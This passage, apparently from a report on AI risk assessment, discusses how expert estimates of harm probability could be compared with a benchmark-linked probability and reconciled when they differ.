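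The modellers said they would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to correct the narrow ones, but had lacked the money and the experts' time. A linked probability could fit into such a process. The experts would first estimate the probability of harm from all the evidence, then see the linked value and explain any large difference. They might have noticed a skill that the benchmarks don't test, or forgotten how rarely attackers succeed at that step.
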